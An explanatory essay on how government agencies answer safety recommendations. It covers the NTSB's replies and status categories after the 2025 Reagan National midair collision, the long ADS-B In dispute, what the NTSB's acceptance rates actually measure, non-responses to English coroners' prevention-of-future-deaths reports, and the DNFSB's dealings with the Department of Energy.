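The replies to the NTSB after the collision near Reagan National Airport are good practice for distinguishing a commitment from a polite acknowledgment. The collision, between a regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter on 29 January 2025, killed all 67 people aboard. The Board finished its investigation a year later. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, makes 50 new recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army.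 The FAA's answers went online on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day window, and The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported on their wording.

The verb is the best place to start when judging an answer. The FAA wrote that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many of the recommendations, including one about the spacing of aircraft at major airports. An agency can do that by holding a meeting. The FAA also promised to "review and enhance" controllers' training on visual separation, in which pilots or controllers keep aircraft apart by sight. This goes a little further, but any change to the syllabus would satisfy it. The answer on helicopter routes is easier to check. The FAA expected to finish an updated order by December 2026, so anyone can ask for the document in January 2027.

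A reader should then check that the addressee has answered the actual request. The Army concurred with all but one of the eight recommendations addressed to it, but in some cases only with "the intent of" the recommendation. This can be reasonable, since the Army may know a better way to achieve the same end, but there is nothing to assess until the Army describes how it will do so. Readers can also easily mistake agreement with the reason for a recommendation for agreement to act.

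Conditions in an answer need the same care. When the Board recommended that the FAA require a particular cockpit system, the FAA answered that it "will initiate rulemaking to address equipage and other operating requirements" and that legislation in Congress could dictate the timing or the approach. Despite its firm wording, this answer commits the FAA only to starting a process, with no date, on a subject wider than the system the Board named. A final rule that required something else, or exempted most aircraft, would be consistent with it.

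An addressee's own count of completed recommendations also needs checking. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had taken steps to fully address seven recommendations and planned to do so for more than half by the end of 2027. An earlier version of the article gave the number as six and the date as the end of 2026. Both versions reported the FAA's view of its own work, but the Board decides whether a recommendation is complete.

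### How the NTSB classifies replies

The Board has the most developed system for making that decision. Every recommendation has a status, and the NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines each one.

| Status | When the Board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | Automatically, on issuing the recommendation |
| Open, response received | A reply has arrived, but the Board members have not yet approved the staff's evaluation |
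| Open, acceptable response | The addressee plans action that would comply once complete |
| Open, acceptable alternate response | The addressee plans something different that would meet the same objective |
| Open, unacceptable response | The addressee disagrees, offers an inadequate substitute or acts too slowly, and the Board asks it to think again |
| Closed, acceptable action | The addressee has done what the Board recommended |
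| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The addressee has met the objective in another way |
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The addressee has done more than the Board envisaged |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The addressee disagrees and the Board expects no further argument to change its mind, or the addressee has taken too long |
| Closed, reconsidered | The addressee has convinced the Board that the recommendation was mistaken, had already complied before receiving it, or was the wrong addressee |
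| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have removed the reason for the recommendation |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation includes what was necessary in the old one |

There are a few other classifications, including one for addressees who never replied. The staff evaluate each reply, and the Board's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, approve the result. The investigators who wrote the recommendation therefore don't make the final decision, though their agency does.

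"Open, acceptable response" is the status most often misread. It means that the addressee has described a good plan. The NTSB tells addressees that any status beginning with "open" means they have not yet satisfied the intent of the recommendation, so a regulator with twenty open, acceptable responses may not have repaired anything. The NTSB asks addressees for an update at every significant milestone, or at least once a year.

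An addressee may propose an alternate action, and the Board then judges whether it achieves the same safety objective as the recommended one. The Board can judge this well only if the recommendation states its objective clearly. If the Board wrote "install this device" without explaining what the device was for, it would have little basis for accepting or rejecting a substitute.

A recommendation can be closed as unacceptable even when it led to real safety improvements. In 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. The Board made 11 recommendations to the FAA, which carried out most of them. According to InvestigateTV, the Board closed two as unacceptable because the FAA had made the changes for commercial airlines but not for other for-hire flights. One of the two concerned equipment that warns pilots when they are on the wrong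 runway. The unacceptable status is accurate for the recommendation as a whole, but it gives a poor idea of how many airline passengers benefited.

The Board can also reiterate an open recommendation when a later accident raises the same issue. In 2016 it asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on all flights under Part 135, the rules for commuter and on-demand operators such as charter companies. It has since reiterated this recommendation, A-16-34, five times. InvestigateTV counted at least 19 deaths in the accidents that prompted the reiterations, including nine in the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Reiteration records that the problem has recurred and makes another refusal harder to defend, but it doesn't restart any legal deadline.

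The NTSB says closing a recommendation usually takes several years. A fairly smooth case began on 4 September 2022, when a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that sets the angle of the horizontal tail, so a nut unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control. The Board made three recommendations to the manufacturer in 2023. De Havilland Canada rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they take the mechanism apart, clarified the assembly instructions and warned operators about an unapproved seal. The Board closed all three recommendations on 15 April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, although the manufacturer's response consisted entirely of documents.

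Recommendations that need a new federal rule take much longer. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed 50 people, the Board made 25 recommendations to the FAA. On the seventeenth anniversary of the crash, Board chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that the Board had closed ten of them as unacceptable and that one was still open with an unacceptable response (Homendy, 2026, *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*).

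The US Code requires the NTSB's annual report to Congress to list every recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation or the Coast Guard that the Board closed as unacceptable. The *Annual Report to Congress 2025* has an appendix for this list. Closing a recommendation as unacceptable is therefore useful even after the Board has given up on persuading the addressee, because it informs Congress, which can legislate, of the disagreement.

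### The case for traffic signals in the cockpit

The recommendation that the FAA answered with a promise to "initiate rulemaking" has the longest history of the 50. It concerns Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Aircraft with ADS-B Out transmit their position, and aircraft with ADS-B In receive those transmissions, so their crews can see nearby traffic on a display and hear an alert if any comes too close. The FAA requires ADS-B Out in certain airspace but has never generally required ADS-B In.

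The National Transportation Safety Board first urged the FAA to require ADS-B In in February 2008, when the agency was writing the rule for ADS-B Out. The FAA declined. In 2019 two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people, and in 2021 the Board recommended that the FAA require both ADS-B Out and In for Part 135 operators.

In the correspondence that followed, according to The Air Current, the FAA first agreed that such systems "contribute to aviation safety" but preferred to encourage voluntary adoption because a rule could "take several years". In 2022 the Board answered that this was not enough. The FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that its existing requirements were adequate and that it "will not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements at this time". It repeated this in 2024. The refusal was less agreeable than the first reply but more useful, because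 it made the agency's position clear.

The collision came the following January. According to Homendy's testimony, the helicopter's crew got no audible alert, but ADS-B In would have given them one 48 seconds before impact. The jet's crew would have had 59 seconds of warning instead of 19.5. The Board named the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In, as a contributing factor. Because the Board was judging the consequences of ignoring its own advice, a sceptic could reasonably ask for someone else to check the finding. The alert times, at least, are specific enough for another investigator to test.

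The FAA's position then seemed to change. Broderick (2025) reports in *FAA Fully Backs ADS-B In Mandate, Senior Official Assures NTSB* that on 1 August 2025, during the Board's hearing on the collision, the acting head of the agency's air traffic organisation fully supported a mandate. The Board met on 27 January 2026 to conclude the investigation. In recommendation A-26-31, it asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with a traffic display and audible alerts, on all aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is mandatory.

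The written reply in May was weaker than what the official had said in August. In July the FAA administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could move forward without Congress but would prefer direction from it. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the Board had found 11 of the FAA's 33 answers unacceptable. In announcing its findings on 14 September, the Board also complained that the FAA had not indicated whether it intended to write rules requiring ADS-B In. The Board had evidently read "equipage and other operating requirements" as narrowly as the words allow. Under the Board's definitions, A-26-31 was then open with an unacceptable response.

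The rest of the progress has been in Congress. On 17 November 2026, Senator Ted Cruz announced that the House and Senate had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In in crowded airspace, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the provisions on military aircraft were still under negotiation the next day. The FAA has promised to send the Board its next update by 31 May 2027.

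If Congress passes the bill and airlines install the equipment, the Board will probably be able to close A-26-31 as acceptable. The closure would be accurate, but, as with the DC-10's door, the duty to respond would not have brought about the change, because the FAA would have acted on an order from Congress after 67 deaths. In a similar earlier case, the Board first recommended a collision avoidance system for civil aircraft after a 1969 collision in Indiana killed 83 people, and Homendy told the senators that it took two decades and a congressional mandate before the FAA implemented one.

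The FAA can act quickly when a recommendation costs less. On 11 March 2025 the Board issued two urgent recommendations, to close a stretch of helicopter route near the airport while certain runways were in use and to find an alternative route. According to the Board's report to Congress, the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. He could do this by changing where helicopters flew, without asking thousands of aircraft owners to buy anything.

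### What the 82% measures

The NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* states that the Board has issued 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them in an acceptable status. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* had already given a success rate of almost 82% when the Board had issued 12,100.

This steadiness is partly arithmetic. In 2025 the Board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable. If it had closed all 67 as unacceptable instead, the all-time rate would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. A regulator could stop cooperating altogether and the all-time rate would barely change for years.

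The rate also depends on whether open recommendations are counted. Of the 15,682 recommendations, 1,143 were still open on 30 September 2025 and 14,539 were closed. If 82% of all recommendations issued ended acceptably, that is about 12,860, or 88% of the closed ones. If the Board's 82% covers only closed recommendations, which its wording does not quite rule out, about 11,920 ended acceptably, or 76% of all those issued.

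The journalists' figures for the FAA look much worse. InvestigateTV counted nearly one-quarter of 1,396 recommendations since 2000, or about 349, as closed unacceptably or replaced. Another 187 were still open, which leaves about 860.

| Recommendations counted | Ended well | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issued, 1967 to September 2025 | about 12,860 | 15,682 | 82% |
| The same, closed ones only | about 12,860 | 14,539 | 88% |
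| Closed as acceptable or unacceptable in 2025 | 67 | 76 | 88% |
| Issued to the FAA since 2000 | about 860 | 1,396 | 62% |
| The same, closed ones only | about 860 | 1,209 | 71% |

The figures for the FAA are rough. The 860 include some recommendations that the Board reconsidered or that events overtook, so the true success rate may be lower. On the other hand, superseded recommendations were not necessarily refused, so it is too harsh to count them all as failures, as the journalists' total tends to suggest. The Board may replace an old request with a better one, and it has a separate status for cases where the addressee had acted acceptably before the replacement.

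Even so, these details can't fully explain the gap between 82% and 62%. The Board's figure covers highways, railways, ships and pipelines as well as aviation, and manufacturers and operators as well as regulators. It goes back to 1967, so most of its recommendations have had decades to reach a good outcome, while the FAA's recent ones are still in dispute. An individual agency can have a very poor record even when the average is 82%, so someone who wants to know whether a particular agency listens needs that agency's figures. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), an article in the railway magazine Trains, reports that journalists who analysed the Federal Railroad Administration's record found that it had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations. That count isn't directly comparable with the Board's 82%, because the journalists looked at what the agency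 had acted on rather than at how the Board had classified its response.

Rates that leave out open recommendations also leave out unacceptable responses to them. The journalists found that about a third of the 187 open recommendations to the FAA, or roughly 62, had unacceptable responses. If the Board closed all 62 as unacceptable, the FAA's closed-only rate would fall from 71% to 68%, although nothing in the aviation system would have changed. The rate based on all recommendations issued would stay at 62%. An issuer should therefore base its rate on all recommendations older than a certain age, perhaps five years, and report how many of those are still open.

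Counts of issued and closed recommendations can also use different units. In its 2025 statistics, the Board counts each new recommendation once, however many recipients it has, but counts closures by recipient. A recommendation to all fifty states could therefore appear as one issued and fifty closed. Dividing the year's 67 acceptable closures by its 131 new recommendations would give 51%, but that figure would be meaningless because the units differ, and also because most of the closures concern recommendations from earlier years.

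### Whether issuers ask for less

An issuer that publishes its acceptance rate has a reason to make recommendations that addressees will accept. Staff can respond to this incentive without acting in bad faith. A drafter who has seen three requests for new rules fail may suggest asking for guidance instead, and a manager who must defend the figures may agree. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they distort the activity it is supposed to measure.

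The Board's conduct over ADS-B In is evidence against the idea that it judges answers to protect its average. After the FAA refused a requirement for Part 135 operators, the Board asked for one covering every aircraft in the relevant airspace. When the House drafted a bill that took a different approach, the Board could have welcomed it as an acceptable alternative. Instead, its members wrote to the House committees that the bill would not implement many of their recommendations, as the NTSB (2026) announced on 26 February. In detailed comments, the NTSB objected that it knew of no "collision mitigation" technology, as the bill called it, and that aircraft need equipment that avoids collisions. It also objected that the FAA's final rule would have to follow the advice of a committee whose terms made ADS-B In unlikely. In July, Homendy (2026) still insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman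 Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all 50 recommendations be implemented.

This is only one case, and softening was least likely here because bereaved families, senators and reporters were watching every word. The temptation to soften would be stronger in a routine recommendation, such as one about a maintenance manual, and any softening would happen before the Board issued it. Outsiders see only the recommendations the Board made, not those its staff considered and dropped.

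At least six of the 33 recommendations to the FAA after the Washington collision ask the agency to reassess, review or evaluate something. Such requests are easier to complete than a new rule, and a rising share of them from any issuer over the years would be a warning sign. But they can be proper when the investigators don't know the answer. For example, the Board wanted collision alerts to keep working closer to the ground but did not know whether this was safe. It asked the FAA to evaluate the idea in A-26-34 and, in A-26-35, to require the change on existing aircraft if the evaluation found it safe. Because of the second recommendation, the FAA can't finish the matter by producing a study. Other issuers could copy the arrangement at no cost.

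An issuer could also keep its requests demanding and grade the replies generously. The Board has room to do this because its members decide whether an alternative meets the objective and whether a refusal was justified. Moving a refusal from "unacceptable" to "reconsidered" would take it off the list that goes to Congress. The ten unacceptable closures after the Colgan crash and the 11 unacceptable answers in September suggest that the Board doesn't routinely grade the FAA's replies generously. A small issuer that depends on its addressees for information or money might find generous grading harder to resist. Consulting addressees on drafts, as European air accident investigators do, catches technical errors but carries a similar risk, because addressees can bargain over a version the public hasn't seen. Publishing the draft later would let people see which changes the addressee obtained.

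A high rate of refusal isn't good in itself, but some refusals may be right. Randy Babbitt, a former FAA administrator, told InvestigateTV that any rule the agency proposes must go through the White House's budget office with an analysis of costs and benefits, while the NTSB has no such limits. InvestigateTV found references to cost-benefit analysis in the correspondence on at least 29 aviation recommendations with an unacceptable status, and the word "cost" in 90. A board that doesn't have to weigh cost should expect some refusals from an agency that does. If it never got any, it would probably be recommending only what the recipients already planned to do.

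The Board's success rate could fall because it was doing better. It reported initiating 356 "safety actions" with industry and other bodies in 2025, 84% more than the year before. If some of these are repairs that companies agreed to make without a formal recommendation, the success rate leaves out those easy cases and reflects mostly the difficult ones. An issuer that set its staff a target for acceptance would discourage them from getting repairs made this way. It would do better to set no target and to publish its results separately for each addressee and each kind of request, so that a completed study doesn't count the same as a new rule.

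## Dealing with silence and refusal

In England and Wales, a coroner can do very little when a prevention of future deaths (PFD) report goes unanswered. Nobody faces a penalty for ignoring one. Once the report is sent, the coroner's only remaining legal power is to decide requests for more time. *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor* (Durran, 2025) describes a coroner at that stage as *functus officio*, meaning that their official task is over.

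### Naming organisations that don't reply

Publicity is the only sanction in use, and ministers were the first to try it. The Ministry of Justice's May 2012 list covered reports sent between April and September 2011. The last replies were due in November 2011, so every organisation had at least five extra months to reply before it was named.

Durran revived the idea on 31 December 2024, and her office has published a new list every six months since. Before the first one, the office contacted every coroner area to check that no reply had arrived and that the coroner had not granted an extension. The law firm Clyde & Co (2026), in *Prevention of Future Death reports - An update*, interprets the lists as a public "badge of dishonour" that the Chief Coroner hoped would be enough to prompt replies. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Update on categorisation of Prevention of Future Death (PFD)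 reports* insists that receiving a report is not a "badge of dishonour", so the lists are meant to shame only those who do not reply.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) brings together the four lists published so far, which contain 25, 12, 9 and 3 reports. The first list covers almost a year and the others about six months each, so these totals could make naming non-responders look more effective than it is. To make the lists comparable, the table below leaves out reports on the first list whose replies were due before 14 June 2024. It also separates the Ministry of Justice and its prison service from everyone else.

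| Replies due | Reports listed | Sent to the Ministry of Justice or prison service | Sent to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June to 13 December 2024 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| 14 December 2024 to 13 June 2025 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 14 June to 12 December 2025 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 13 December 2025 to 14 June 2026 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The ministry that published the list in 2012 had the most unanswered reports on the 2024 list. Of the 25 reports on that first list, 10 had gone to the ministry or the prison service. Neither has appeared on a list since. Embarrassment may well explain this, since the ministry is also responsible for coroner policy. However, Durran also sent coroners updated contact details for government departments, with the ministry's help, so some of the earlier reports may have gone to the wrong address.

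Other addressees improved later. The number of reports sent to them went from nine to twelve and back to nine in the first year of naming, then fell to three. The total number of reports issued fell too little to explain this. Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025, 8% fewer than the year before, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026).

The June 2026 list also includes no reports from 2026, and all three of its missing replies were due by 16 February. Each earlier list included at least one reply due within three weeks of the end of its period. About 3% of the reports issued in 2025 (20 reports) have appeared on a list. At that rate, about half a dozen of the reports issued between January and mid-April 2026 should have been listed. Some confirmations may have come late, since the Chief Coroner's office lists a report only after the coroner's office confirms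 that a reply is missing, and the procedures for extensions and publication both changed in 2026. Addressees may instead have become more punctual that spring. The list due at the end of December 2026 should help to settle this.

Naming an addressee works only if it cares what readers of a judicial website think. A hospital trust or a government department probably does. But the lists also include a pharmacy, a nursing home, a music festival and the American question-and-answer website Quora, and their customers are unlikely to find out that they were named. Clyde & Co's review of the judiciary's website in March 2026 suggested that two replies were two years overdue.

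That finding may be unfair to the two organisations, because the lists are not a reliable guide to who is still silent. The December 2024 list still has 25 entries in the 2026 version of the page, although Durran counted only 16 reports from all of 2024 that still lacked a reply by September 2025. Some names evidently stay up after a reply has come. The lists also show organisations under the heading "Sent To", so when one 2025 entry includes the Department of Health and Social Care, an NHS trust and two medical royal colleges, among others, a reader can't tell whether all of them failed to reply or only one. Anyone who copies the idea should list each silent addressee separately and add the date of its reply once it arrives.

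### Why the response rates disagree

Researchers and officials give very different figures for how often addressees reply. In published case series, where researchers gather the reports on one kind of death and look for replies, about half of the reports or fewer have one. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project that collects the reports from the judiciary's website, found no response to 28% of reports and only some of the expected responses to another 14%. Durran counted 16 reports without a response among the 713 issued in 2024.

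| Figure | What it counts | Reports with at least one reply missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published case series | Published replies to reports on one kind of death | About half or more |
| Preventable Deaths Tracker | Published replies to all the reports it collects | 42% |
| Durran, for reports issued in 2024 | Replies that coroners had not received by September 2025, leaving out extensions | 2% |

Most of the gap probably comes from replies that coroners received but the public cannot read. An addressee sends its reply to the coroner, who must forward it to the Chief Coroner, who usually publishes it. If the coroner's office forgets to forward the reply, or the Chief Coroner withholds it, researchers will count it as missing even though the addressee met its legal duty. Durran's office had to check with every coroner area before naming anyone, which suggests that its own files did not include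 every reply that coroners had received.

The figures also cover different periods. Researchers have reports going back to 2013, but nobody compiled a national list of missing replies between the ministry's bulletins and December 2024. Some organisations may have ignored coroners much more often in those years, which the official figure for 2024 would not show.

Even for 2024, the 2% measures only whether organisations eventually replied. It leaves out those that missed the deadline and answered later, including those that answered after Durran named them. Of the 713 reports issued in 2024, 29 (4%) have appeared on a list, and others may have received late replies before the list came out. A court or regulator would need the date of every reply to know whether the 56-day limit works, and neither the lists nor the annual report gives those dates.

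The non-response rate also depends on whether reports or recipients are counted. In the six months covered by the 2012 bulletin, coroners sent 210 reports to 291 recipients, and the ministry described both totals as the number of reports issued. Suppose 21 of those recipients had not replied, each about a different report. Then 10% of the reports would have been missing a reply, but only 7% of the recipients would have failed to respond. The tracker avoids some of this confusion by counting partial responses separately, while Durran's figure of 16 combines reports that nobody answered with reports that most recipients answered.

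The tracker's figure is better for judging whether the public can hold organisations to their promises, because the public cannot use a reply that has not been published. Durran's figure is better for deciding whether a penalty is necessary. Quoting the tracker's 28% as the share of organisations that defy coroners, as campaigners may be tempted to do, blames the organisations for a problem in the coroners' filing. A 2026 change requires coroners to send each report and its replies together, which should bring the two figures closer.

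### When the addressee refuses

An English coroner cannot argue with an addressee who refuses and gives reasons. American law goes much further for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the Secretary of Energy can refuse a recommendation, but must consider it twice and explain the refusal to Congress.

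Recommendation 2020-1 went through the whole procedure. In August 2018 the department had proposed changes to its main regulation on nuclear safety. The DNFSB thought these would weaken the regulation and recommended eleven changes of its own, on subjects such as ageing buildings, how the department classifies facilities by hazard and how often it must approve a contractor's safety analysis.

| Step | What the law requires | What happened with 2020-1 |
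|---|---|---|
| Draft | The DNFSB sends the Secretary a draft with its evidence at least 30 days before the final version. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, or longer if the DNFSB agrees | The department commented on 17 December 2019 |
| Publication | The DNFSB publishes the recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments for 30 days | The DNFSB issued it on 21 February 2020 and it appeared on 13 March |
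| Response | The Secretary accepts or rejects each part within 45 days of publication, or up to 90 if the DNFSB agrees, and publishes the answer | The Secretary answered on 11 June 2020, partly accepting three parts and rejecting eight |
| Reaffirmation | If the Secretary rejects anything, the DNFSB must reaffirm or revise the recommendation | The DNFSB did both on 1 June 2021 |
| Final decision | The Secretary decides again within 30 days, publishes reasons and reports to six committees of Congress | The Secretary accepted it on 8 September 2021 and reported to Congress in October |
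| Implementation plan | The Secretary sends a plan within 90 days of publishing the decision, or 135 after explaining the delay to Congress, and completes it within a year or reports why not | The department wrote a plan with 17 milestones |

Congress added the draft stage in 2013 so that the Secretary would be informed and could contribute before the DNFSB decided. The DNFSB must publish the Secretary's related correspondence with the final recommendation, which limits private bargaining over the draft.

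The Secretary's first answer came on the ninetieth day after publication, the last day the law could allow. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020), the department rejected five parts of the recommendation because it was already considering those subjects in its current rule-making, and the other three because they were outside the scope of that rule-making. It therefore treated both overlap with the rule-making and lack of overlap as grounds for rejection. For the three out-of-scope parts, the department promised a "regulatory analysis" of whether to propose further changes.

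The department published its final rule in October 2020. The DNFSB took almost a year to respond to the Secretary's refusal, which the law permits because its deadlines apply only to the Secretary. The Secretary then took 99 days to make a decision that should have taken 30. By this time Jennifer Granholm had replaced Dan Brouillette as Secretary after a change of president, and the department's answer changed from partial to full acceptance.

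The Department of Energy promised less in its second answer than the label implied. The DNFSB had again asked it to write the principle of defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, into its regulation. The department rejected an earlier version of this request in 2020 and accepted the request in 2021, but both times it promised only a regulatory analysis. In a letter included in the department's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), Granholm maintained that the existing rules gave adequate protection. American agencies have to consider public comments before they settle on a new rule, so the department couldn't promise the rule's contents in advance, but this was equally true in 2020. An issuer that counted acceptances would record a great improvement in the department's attitude, even though its offer on this point hadn't changed.

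The department did make firmer commitments on other parts the second time. For example, it agreed to set requirements for periodic reviews of its facilities' safety documents, and to have someone independent examine why contractors had struggled to submit good documents each year. It is hard to say how much of this the procedure achieved. It forced the department to defend eight rejections in public, with weak arguments that the DNFSB could then answer. It also kept the question open long enough for a different administration to consider it, which may have mattered more.

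If the DNFSB finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the president, rather than the Secretary, decides whether to accept the recommendation and must give Congress the reasons. A Secretary who has accepted a recommendation can still decide that carrying it out is impracticable for budgetary reasons, or would affect the department's ability to meet its annual nuclear weapons requirements. The Secretary must then report this to the president and the committees, so that people with power over the budget learn when money is the obstacle.

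A final refusal doesn't have to end the correspondence. In June 2019 the DNFSB recommended better protection at the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handle a radioactive form of hydrogen. It warned that an accident could expose a significant number of people to enough radiation to cause acute sickness or death. The Secretary of Energy rejected the recommendation in a final decision published a year later (Department of Energy, 2020). In October 2023 the DNFSB used a separate power to require an annual report and briefing from the department on what it was doing to make workers at the site safer. The DNFSB set aside the disputed remedy and kept asking about the danger, which was a sensible way to treat a refusal. The 2026 report was due on 4 April, but the department had not sent it by July.

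### When the department stopped answering

The Department of Energy said it had completed 11 of the 17 milestones in its plan for Recommendation 2020-1 before October 2024. It then postponed three of the most important ones, including a new order, due in December 2024, that would replace ambiguous requirements for the safety documents governing each facility. In May 2025 the department told the DNFSB that it could not estimate when it would finish any of the three, because it did not yet understand the effects of changes within the department.

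Lee (2026), writing as a member of the DNFSB, reported these delays to Congress on 6 January. She noted that the department could have revised its plan to suit new circumstances but had not proposed any changes. Several later steps depended on the three late ones, and two of them had been due on 1 September 2025, according to a list the DNFSB sent to the Secretary that August. One was a proposal to write the updated method of classifying facilities into the regulation. The department was still sending some late answers in 2025. DNFSB (2025) recorded that a report on another recommendation arrived in September, five months after it was due.

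By the summer the department had almost stopped answering the DNFSB. Lee's second letter to Congress (2026), dated 10 July, reported that the department had responded to three of the DNFSB's reporting requirements and to "none of the implementation plan commitments" that had come due or remained outstanding between January and June. The department had completed 11 milestones before that period. In April the DNFSB had written to the Secretary, Chris Wright, listing everything overdue and asking for a plan by 30 May, but he had not replied.

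The department had also started to withhold information that the DNFSB needs to find problems. Lee listed eight explicit refusals, including access to a regular telephone call about safety that DNFSB staff had long been able to join. Some refusals followed a March memorandum from the department's senior leaders, which Lee considered inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. The DNFSB had to abandon some reviews, including one of the electrical testers at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The testers have to keep stray electricity out of nuclear explosives. According to Lee, the department considered much of the withheld material internal, preliminary or outside the DNFSB's responsibility. The department may have been right about some items, but Lee objected that the two agencies had agreed in writing in 2022, at Congress's direction, on access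 of this kind.

Matters had improved little by the autumn. On 23 July, ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026) reported that the DNFSB had suspended many of its routine reports. In August, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigning article, pointed out that the DNFSB had only one of its five members left and so could not issue formal recommendations. It blamed administrations of both parties for leaving the seats empty. On 23 November, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) explained why the DNFSB still lacked full access to the Nevada site where the department carries out nuclear experiments.

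The 1988 law deals with refusal much better than with silence. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the DNFSB must reply, and the Secretary must then decide again and report the reasons to six congressional committees. If the Secretary accepts it but takes more than a year to carry out the plan, he must tell the same committees why and when he will finish. But he doesn't have to reconsider anything, the DNFSB has no formal chance to reply, and the law sets no further step if he misses the new date or never sends the report.

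Lee's letter offers part of a remedy. When the department left a request for information unanswered for a long time, the DNFSB treated the silence as a "constructive denial" and reported it to Congress alongside the explicit refusals. A statute could apply the same rule to recommendations and to promises made in response to them. If a deadline passed without a reply or an extension, the law would treat the addressee as having refused without reasons, and the consequences of a refusal would apply automatically. The statute should also let a single remaining member or the agency's senior staff send notices of these refusals. Otherwise a government could silence the agency by leaving its seats vacant.

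### Who should enforce the duty

Durran would not want English coroners to do any of this. She thinks it is right that a coroner's power ends when the report goes out, because "coroners are judges, not regulators". A coroner's main task is to find out how someone died, and reporting is secondary. A coroner may not tell a hospital what to do, and so has no agreed standard for judging whether it has done enough. A coroner who spent months pressing a hospital over one death might also have to conduct an impartial inquest into another death there.

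Delays and underfunding add a practical difficulty. Inquests already took more than 31 weeks on average in 2025, and Durran reports that many local authorities underfund their coroners. Her office has been doing less work on reports after publication. It no longer sorts them into categories, and it considers learning from them a job for government departments and other bodies. Her next annual report, published on 10 September (Chief Coroner, 2026), focuses on specialist groups of coroners and consistency between coroners.

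This is a strong argument against having coroners grade replies, but a much weaker one against having them deal with missing ones. A coroner can see that 56 days have passed without having an opinion about how to run a ward, and judges routinely impose deadlines. Durran also acknowledges that some replies never come because nobody can enforce the duty, and she attributes the public's demands that coroners monitor what happens to the lack of any system for overseeing responses.

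#### Fines

A fine is the obvious penalty for silence. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 already lets coroners fine someone up to £1,000 for ignoring a notice to produce evidence. Parliament could extend that power to cover unanswered PFD reports without asking coroners to judge the content of replies.

Fining organisations that do not respond would probably bring in more letters, but not necessarily useful ones. A company could avoid the fine by sending two paragraphs from its solicitor. Fining an NHS trust takes money from the service the coroner wanted to make safer. A £1,000 fine means little to a large company, and collecting it from one based abroad could cost more than the fine. Fines would also give recipients a reason to contest reports in the High Court, which might make coroners more reluctant to write them. The gain would be small, since the latest list of unanswered reports has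 only three entries. A modest fine for organisations that ignore both a report and a reminder seems reasonable, but it should not be the main remedy.

#### Regulators

A coroner can send a copy of a report to a regulator, which may have the power to inspect the addressee or restrict its licence. This already happens informally. When the Ministry of Justice described the reply about large initial doses of medicine at Sunderland Royal Hospital in 2012, it added that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, checked whether they followed national safety alerts. An inspector can visit the ward, which a coroner cannot do after an inquest. A regulator is also better placed than a judge to decide whether a remedy is adequate.

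But regulators sometimes fail to reply themselves. The December 2024 list includes reports sent to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, and to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police. Many other addressees, such as a professional association or a website, have no regulator with an obvious interest in the matter. Referral works best as a routine step for hospitals, care homes and others whose regulator already visits them. The law would also need to make the regulator report back, since it might not reply to the coroner either.

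#### A national body

INQUEST, a charity that supports families after deaths in custody and other deaths involving the state, has proposed a more ambitious remedy. Under its proposal, an independent public body called a National Oversight Mechanism would collect and analyse the recommendations of inquests, inquiries and official reviews, and follow up what organisations do about them. This body would do the work that Durran thinks judges should not do. It could also notice when many coroners had raised the same concern with different hospitals, which no single coroner is in a position to see.

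In February 2025, in its response to the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, the government made a narrower commitment to publish an online record of recommendations made by public inquiries. The inquiry had asked for a record, required by law, that also covered recommendations from coroners and parliamentary committees and gave reasons for any refusal. The government's version would make promises easier to find, but nobody would have the job of checking whether organisations had kept them.

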